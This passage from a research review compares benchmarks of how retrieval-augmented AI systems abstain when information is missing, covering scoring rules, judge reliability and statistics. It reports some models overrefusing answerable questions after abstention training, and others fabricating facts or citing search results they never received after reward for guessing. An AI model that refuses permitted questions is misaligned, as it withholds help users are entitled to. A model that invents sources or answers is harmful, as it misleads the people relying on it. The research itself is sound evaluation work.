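Over a whole test, the score is the share of correct answers minus k times the share of wrong ones. OpenAI's system was correct on 94.8% of responses and abstained on 3.3%, which leaves 1.9% wrong and gives 0.948 − 4 × 0.019 = 0.872. Do Rosario and colleagues also score any answer to one of their 18 canaries as −4, even if it is true. Six of the system's 3,000 responses were true answers to canaries. Each dropped from 1 to −4, which lowers the overall score by 6 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.01, to 0.862. Under this rule, p must be the chance that the answer is both correct and in the documents, so a model that is certain of a fact only from memory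 should still decline.

As with the joint score, the order of the systems can depend on the setting. Google's system led CustomGPT.ai's by 0.793 to 0.767 with k at 4, but trailed by 0.588 to 0.645 with k at 9, which requires 90% confidence. Each system's score falls linearly as k rises, so the two tie at a k of about 5.6, or 85% confidence. The score also depends on the mix of questions. Canaries made up only 1.8% of this test, and a larger share would have lowered Google's score much more, because its system answered almost all of them.

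Do Rosario and colleagues didn't tell the systems about the penalty, so they measured how cautious the products are as sold, not how well they adapt to a stated risk. Developers now use similar penalties in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one method, TruthRL, that sets the penalty to 1, and another that trains a separate model for each penalty. A model that had fully learned TruthRL's penalty would answer whenever it was more than 50% confident. On a test with k at 4, its answers at 50% to 80% confidence would lose points on average, even if it judged its confidence perfectly.

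### How well judges match people

All these measures depend on the labels, so testers need to know how often the judge is right. Peng and colleagues had three authors label 150 responses and compared their labels with those of three judge models. On acceptability, GPT-4o matched the human labels 84.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 83.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.3%. The best and worst judges differ by four responses, which is too small a gap to rank them. The study also mixed several kinds of unanswerable request and used responses from one simple system.

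Thakur and colleagues had three students label 70 responses to unanswerable questions as abstentions, denials or attempted answers. Their judge model matched the students' majority label on 67 of the 70 (96%). It also agreed with individual students more than they agreed with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were over refusals followed by a denial. Two other judge models relabelled 1,008 responses and matched the main judge on 92.8% and 86.8% of them, again disagreeing mostly over refusals followed by a denial.

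The 96% and 84% aren't directly comparable. Whether a response denies that an item exists is a more concrete judgment than whether the response is acceptable, and the samples differ. The students also labelled no responses to answerable questions, so the 96% doesn't show how well the judge spots needless refusals.

An error rate of 16% adds noise and also shrinks the measured differences between systems. Suppose a judge correctly labels 84% of acceptable responses and 84% of unacceptable ones. A system with a true acceptable ratio of 90% would then score 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77.2%, and one with a true ratio of 80% would score 70.4%. The gap falls from 10 points to 6.8. If the judge also mislabels one system's responses more often than another's because of their style, it could reverse the systems' order.

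Judging whether an answer is correct is harder still. Thakur and colleagues' three accuracy judges ranked systems almost identically, but their average scores differed by up to 12.1 percentage points because some were more lenient. Two judges also favoured their own model families, by 1.0 and 1.8 points. Accuracy figures from tests with different judges are therefore not comparable, though rankings by the same judges are more reliable.

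Using several judges helps if they come from different companies. Do Rosario and colleagues used three, which all agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. This figure measures agreement among models, not with people, and the task was easy because each judge compared a short answer with a short reference. The few disagreements still mattered. When one judge reached its daily quota, the other two graded 815 responses without it. Adding its votes later changed 12 grades, 10 of them in favour of the authors' own product.

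Their trial runs also revealed a more basic fault in the separate model that sorted responses into attempts and abstentions before grading. It was failing without an error message, and the fallback would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer. Before a full run, a tester should pass a few obvious abstentions, denials and answers through the whole scoring program and check the results.

For a new test, it is worth having two people label about 50 of the responses the judge assigned to each label, including some responses to answerable questions. Using equal numbers ensures that rare labels get checked, but the tester then has to weight each label by how often it occurs in the full test to estimate the judge's overall error rate.

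### How many questions, and how to compare systems

The number of questions limits how precisely a test can measure any rate. For a rate r measured on n unrelated questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

| Questions | Margin if the rate is 50% | Margin if the rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 300 | ±6 points | ±5 points |
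| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

Here n is the number of questions of one kind, so testers need a separate set of 100 or 300 control questions. For small samples, or rates near 0% or 100%, testers should use the Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes and which never extends below 0% or above 100%.

As with the canaries, n is the number of different questions, not the number of trials. The simplest way to handle repeats is to average them for each question and treat each average as one observation. In Do Rosario and colleagues' study, roughly 1% to 3% of outcomes changed from one run to the next, so three runs were enough to show that chance variation was small.

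Questions from the same source page can be related too. If each page supplies m questions and the results for two questions from one page have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 questions, 10 per page, and a correlation of 0.1 between questions from the same page, the effective sample size is about 158. A tester can account for this correlation with a bootstrap, which draws pages at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting scores indicates the uncertainty. The same method works for the joint score and the penalty score, which have no simple formula for the margin of error.

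When two systems answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose one chatbot abstains on 210 of 300 out-of-database questions and another on 195. Treated as separate samples, 70% and 65% are too close to distinguish (p ≈ 0.19, meaning that equally good systems would differ at least this much about 19% of the time). But suppose both chatbots behaved the same way on 265 questions, only the first abstained on 25, and only the second abstained on 10. If they were equally good, the 35 differing questions should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur about 1.7% of the time. This method is McNemar's test, which Thakur and colleagues use for all their paired comparisons. It requires the label for every question, not only the totals.

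Comparing many systems produces some differences by chance. Four systems make six pairs, so Do Rosario and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by six to give 0.0083. The difference between OpenAI's and Google's systems had a p-value of 0.0084, just above the threshold, and they rightly call it marginal. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and the threshold falls to about 0.0003. Thakur and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false and misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni.

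The tester should also set the label rules, the weights and k before looking at the results. In Peng and colleagues' study, moving the weight from 0.7 to 0.72 would change whether the default or the stricter prompt wins.

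## What the tests have found

A builder can change four parts of a retrieval-augmented system that affect abstention: the retrieval, the prompt, the model that writes the answer, and what the search tool returns when it finds nothing useful. Most of the evidence on retrieval and models comes from DECLINECRAFT, on which Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models released between December 2024 and April 2026. They include downloadable models of up to 235 billion parameters and smaller commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but no Anthropic models. The team tested thirteen models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before replying, making 40 combinations of model and setting in total.

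### One search or several

The table shows averages over the 40 combinations. The first three rows concern the unanswerable questions and the last two the answerable ones.

| | No retrieval | One search, five chunks | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstained** | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| **Denied the premise** | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| **Answered anyway** | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
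| **Attempted answerable questions** | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| **Accuracy on answerable questions** | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search more than tripled the abstention rate. The increase was statistically significant for 38 of the 40 combinations, and none had a significant decrease. Related passages can lead a model to answer, as Amiraz and colleagues found, but the model can also check the question against them, as Gemma 4 31B did with the pages on the four older kinds of horse armour.

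Some of the gain may come from the prompt, which was worded differently in the two conditions. With retrieval, the model could decline by saying that the context lacked the answer, whereas without retrieval it had to say that it didn't know.

The further rounds work as follows:

1. The model receives the first five chunks and judges whether they are sufficient to answer the question.
2. If they aren't, it writes one to five follow-up questions.
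3. The retriever returns up to five more chunks, divided among those questions.
4. The model judges the larger set and may ask for one more round before it answers.

Abstention fell significantly for 30 of the 40 combinations and rose significantly for none, while accuracy improved by only 0.8 points. If the housing agency considers a lost abstention and a lost correct answer equally bad, the extra rounds help overall only when more than 10 / (10 + 0.8), or about 93%, of tenants' questions are answerable.

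The question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature newer than the knowledge base, shows how extra searches can mislead a model. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three archetypes for the creature, which has twelve. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, claimed that "Magma Cube" was another name for the Sulfur Cube, and listed three sizes.

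More text explains some of the drop. For 11 models, the team also ran a single search that returned ten chunks. Average abstention was 56.8% with five chunks, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated searching. Repeated searching can supply up to 15 chunks, but it also changes the queries and adds a step in which the model judges its context, so the experiment can't separate these causes. In that step, the model is asked whether the context is sufficient and what is missing, with no hint that the answer might not exist. Thakur and colleagues based the step partly on work by Roy Xie and colleagues on over-searching (searching more than a question needs).

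### How many chunks, and how well ranked

Eight of the models answered using one, two, three, five and ten chunks from a single search. The averages below come from the published results for each model.

| Chunks | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

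Going from one retrieved chunk to three raises accuracy by 13.5 points and lowers abstention by less than 4. Going from three to ten raises accuracy by 4 points and lowers abstention by 5. Three to five chunks therefore seems a sensible range for this wiki, though longer chunks or a different subject could shift it.

Better search had a similar effect, lowering abstention while raising accuracy. Across 12 models, plain keyword search gave the highest abstention (59.4%) and the lowest accuracy (65.7%). The default search, which combines keywords and embeddings, gave 54.7% abstention and 70.1% accuracy. Adding both reranking and query rewriting, in which another model turns the question into three short searches, gave 49.8% abstention and 71.4% accuracy. Abstention probably fell because a better search finds text more closely related to the missing fact.

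These differences are less certain than the effect of retrieval itself. Abstention fell for all 12 models when the team added rewriting and reranking. If the models were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 4,096 tries, but they were not independent because all 12 received the same chunks. Only 3 of the 60 individual comparisons with the default search were statistically significant.

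In UAEval4RAG, Peng and colleagues also tested 27 combinations of embedding model, search method, reranker and query rewriting, with GPT-4o writing the answers. When they scored answerable and unanswerable requests together, no combination was among the best three for both TriviaQA and MuSiQue. In one TriviaQA system, adding GPT-4o as a reranker raised the acceptable ratio from 49.0% to 54.3% but cut correctness from 88.4% to 77.6%. The reranker in DECLINECRAFT moved both rates the other way, so a builder can't assume that reranking will make a system more or less cautious.

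### The prompt

Peng and colleagues compared three prompts, again with GPT-4o. The default prompt has no special instructions about declining to answer, and the other two add increasingly restrictive ones.

| Prompt | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: acceptable | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| **More restrictive** | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
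| **Most restrictive** | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The middle prompt appears to improve results on TriviaQA without a drawback, but it lowered correctness by 5 points on MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts. The most restrictive prompt was a poor tradeoff on both datasets. On MuSiQue, it cut correct answers by two-thirds compared with the default and raised the acceptable ratio by only 2.2 points over the middle prompt.

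However, the acceptable ratio covers all six kinds of unanswerable request in equal numbers, and out-of-database requests probably contributed little to its rise from 53.2% to 84.3%. In another GPT-4o system on TriviaQA, 81% of responses to out-of-database requests were acceptable, compared with 17% for requests that left out essential information. Even a rise from 81% to 100% on out-of-database requests would add only about 3 points to the average of the six kinds, which rose by 31 points.

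PolicyBench gives more direct evidence that prompts affect how models handle missing information. Its conservative prompt raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 40% to 61%. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

### The format of the retrieved text

Even the layout of the passages may matter. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested personal assistants that run on a user's own device and answer from past conversations, here taken from a simulation of 50 people over 15 days. Some questions ask about things nobody mentioned. For example, if Alice gave the time of her medical appointment but never its cost, the assistant should decline to state the cost. Matched questions ask about things people did mention, and the score is the share of both kinds that the assistant handles correctly.

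Zhang and Ma gave five downloadable models the same retrieved passages both as plain text and as JSON, which puts text in labelled fields for software to process.

| Model | JSON | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.5% | 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.5% | 70.8% |

Only the JSON version included a set of policy rules, so the instructions changed along with the format. The results therefore show the effect of the whole prompt, and the format may account for only part of it.

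A higher score doesn't always mean better judgement either. In a basic setup with no search step, all three Qwen3 models scored 58.8%, although the largest has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. That would happen if 58.8% of the questions were about things nobody mentioned and all three models declined to answer every question. If so, the smallest model's 59.2% with plain text could also come from declining almost every question.

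### Choosing a model

In DECLINECRAFT, abstention rates after one search ranged from 13% to 88%. The table shows a selection of these results, with reasoning turned off where the team could do so.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable | Attempted answerable | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
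| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

Qwen3.5 27B was the most accurate model on answerable questions but abstained on barely a third of the unanswerable ones. Someone choosing a model by accuracy alone would pick it over Gemma 4 31B, which abstained more than twice as often.

Larger models gave more accurate answers, with a rank correlation of +0.60 between total parameters and accuracy across the 20 downloadable models. The correlation between parameters and abstention was −0.24, which was not significant. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. Results within model families were mixed. Gemma 3 improved from 56.7% at 4 billion parameters to 71.3% at 27 billion, while Qwen3 with reasoning off scored 50.7%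 at 4 billion, 35.0% at 8 billion and 52.3% at 32 billion.

Release date had no significant correlation with abstention either (−0.16 across all 27 models). The correlation rises to +0.47 if denials count as abstentions, because newer models more often tell the player that the item doesn't exist.

Peng and colleagues compared how three older models handled out-of-database requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded acceptably to 95% of them on TriviaQA and 97% on MuSiQue, GPT-4o to 81% and 85%, and Gemini Pro to 77% and 79%. Claude led partly because it was more cautious in general, answering only 55% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, while GPT-4o answered 78%.

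### Reasoning before the answer

Without retrieval, switching reasoning on lowered abstention by 14 points on average for the 13 models that allow both settings. The decrease was significant for eight of them, and none had a significant increase. When Thakur and colleagues compared responses to the same questions, 372 had changed from abstention (not recalling the item) to denial (saying the item isn't in the game), and only 51 had changed the other way. Perhaps longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to move from abstention to denial. If denials count as correct along with abstentions, reasoning no longer lowers the average rate of correct responses.

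With one search, the average effect of reasoning on abstention almost disappeared (−0.9 points) because increases in some models offset decreases in others. Reasoning raised abstention by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount for the other seven. Abstention rose from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3 8B and fell from 83.3% to 65.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on fewer unanswerable questions (73.7%, down from 87.7%) but attempted more answerable ones (96.0%, up from 78.7%). Without reasoning, it had often abstained needlessly. Builders should therefore test a model on both kinds of question, using the reasoning setting that users will get.

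### Training a model to abstain

Like the smaller Trust-Align 3B discussed earlier, Trust-Align 7B abstains well but refuses too much. It abstains on 89.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempts only 42.7% of the answerable ones. The training roughly halved accuracy on answerable questions, from 49.1% to 22.7% for the 3B model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the 7B model. On the questions it still attempted, the 3B model scored 52.2%, compared with 50.3% for the model it was trained from. If the training had taught it to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong, its score should have risen much more.

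The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because its developers trained it to answer only from documents, while DECLINECRAFT also accepts answers from memory. But the retriever supplied the intended chunk for 91% of the answerable questions, so even a system that answers only from documents should not have declined more than half of them, as Trust-Align did.

Abstain-R1 3B does better, abstaining on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 73.1% of the answerable ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from the prompt supplied with the model. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions with DECLINECRAFT's prompt and on 75.7% with Abstain-R1's. Training added the remaining 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without special training, has the same abstention rate and attempts more of the answerable questions.

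### A search tool that can refuse

In their index-hole test, Chandradevan and colleagues changed the search tool so that it could return the message "No reliable results were found for this query" instead of its best matches, along with a note that the index might not contain the information. They compared this with a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence.

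In the main experiment, the unanswerable questions were identified to the program in advance, and it rejected every search for them. The table shows abstention rates on those questions, averaged over Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

| Agent | Ordinary search | Instruction in system prompt | Tool refuses | Tool refuses and suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
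| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not run | 1% | 5% |

The refusal raised average abstention from 23% to 97% for the two Qwen3 models and from 28% to 57% for Haiku. Abstention also varied with the refusal's wording. It averaged 79.5% across the three agents with a bare code meaning "no result", 83.7% with the explanation, and 92.5% when the explanation also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". When the usual passages followed a warning that they might be irrelevant, the agents still answered most of the questions, abstaining on only 29.2%, compared with 24.4% for ordinary search.

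Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in the test, mostly answered from memory when the tool refused. They were right on 39% of questions, but Sonnet was wrong on 35% to 45% and Opus on 46% to 47%. About a quarter of Sonnet's runs ended with no final answer, which the team counts separately from abstention. The basic prompt doesn't forbid answers from memory, so these answers didn't clearly violate it. An explicit rule in the system prompt worked better on these models than the tool's refusal, but they still abstained on only 17% of questions on average.

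Search-R1 is a small model whose developers trained it to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the reference. Saying "unknown" never earned a reward, and the model almost never says it. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a search result it had never received. This is an extreme case of the guessing that Kalai and colleagues attribute to accuracy scores.

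### When the tool has to detect the gap itself

A deployed search tool doesn't know in advance which questions its index can answer, so it needs a trigger that decides when to refuse. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several:

- **Search scores.** A simple statistical model uses 14 features of the keyword scores, such as the top score and the gaps below it, to predict whether the search succeeded.
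- **Reranker.** The tool refuses when a reranker's scores for the passages are too low.
- **Judge.** A language model rejects passages that don't support an answer, and the tool refuses if none remain.

They set the thresholds for the first two on separate questions, so that no more than 5% of the answerable ones were wrongly refused. They also ran the reranker with a 10% limit. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions first in each cell and HotpotQA second.

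| Trigger | Unanswerable questions with a refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0% | 15 / 12% | 0 / 0% |
| Search scores | 16 / 37% | 26 / 26% | 5 / 7% |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 26 / 39% | 29 / 32% | 4 / 6% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46 / 61% | 45 / 45% | 8 / 11% |
| Judge | 61 / 71% | 54 / 57% | 28 / 34% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100 / 100% | 91 / 97% | 0 / 0% |

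The realistic triggers achieve at most about half of the possible gain, and the best of them also blocks searches for many answerable questions. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the agent. On HotpotQA, the judge lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1 point for Qwen3-8B, 8 for Qwen3-32B and almost 9 for Haiku.

Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the trigger is the bottleneck for agents that obey refusals. That fits the Qwen3 models, which usually search once or twice, better than it fits Haiku. With the search-score trigger, Haiku received at least one refusal on 46% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 67% of the unanswerable HotpotQA items, yet its abstention rate rose by only 3 points and 1 point, respectively. Haiku searches four to six times per question, so after one refusal it can usually get passages from another search.

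Frequent searching also makes false refusals more likely. If a trigger wrongly refuses 2% of searches, an agent that searches six times will get at least one false refusal on 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of answerable questions. A builder should therefore set the threshold using the agent's own searches. The team set the threshold using Qwen3-8B's searches, and the search-score trigger gave Haiku a false refusal on 12% to 14% of answerable questions.

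### Why the figures differ between studies

The same model can abstain at very different rates on two tests. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B abstained on 35% of DECLINECRAFT's unanswerable questions after one search, but on 12% to 15% of the index-hole questions with ordinary search. Qwen3-32B abstained on 52% of the DECLINECRAFT questions, compared with 21% and 41% of the index-hole questions.

| | DECLINECRAFT | UAEval4RAG | Index-hole test | MEMARENA |
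|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 27, released up to April 2026 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro | Two Qwen3 models, four Claude models, Search-R1 | Five downloadable models, up to 32 billion parameters |
| **Missing information** | New items in a game | Recent news, plus five other kinds of request | Older facts from Wikipedia | Details absent from simulated conversations |
| **Answers from memory** | Allowed | Unacceptable unless the reply notes the missing data | Allowed by the basic prompt | Impossible, because the people are invented |
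| **Success** | Abstaining without a denial or a guess | Refusing or noting the missing data | Answering "unknown" or similar | Declining, or answering a control correctly |

Memory explains little of the difference for Qwen3-8B, which correctly recalled only 3% to 4% of the missing answers in the index-hole test. The questions may explain more, since those in DECLINECRAFT are about things with unfamiliar names, while many in the index-hole test are about people and places that a model has some information about. The prompts also differ, as DECLINECRAFT's gives the model a sentence for declining that refers to the supplied context, while the index-hole instruction is to answer "unknown" if the model can't answer the question.

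GPT-4o's results vary even more. It responded acceptably to 81% to 85% of UAEval4RAG's out-of-database requests but abstained on at most 61% of PolicyBench's questions. In PolicyBench, the entries remaining in the knowledge base come from the same policy area and may imply the answer. The retrieval components probably matter too, because the results of Liu and colleagues' three GPT-4o systems differed widely.
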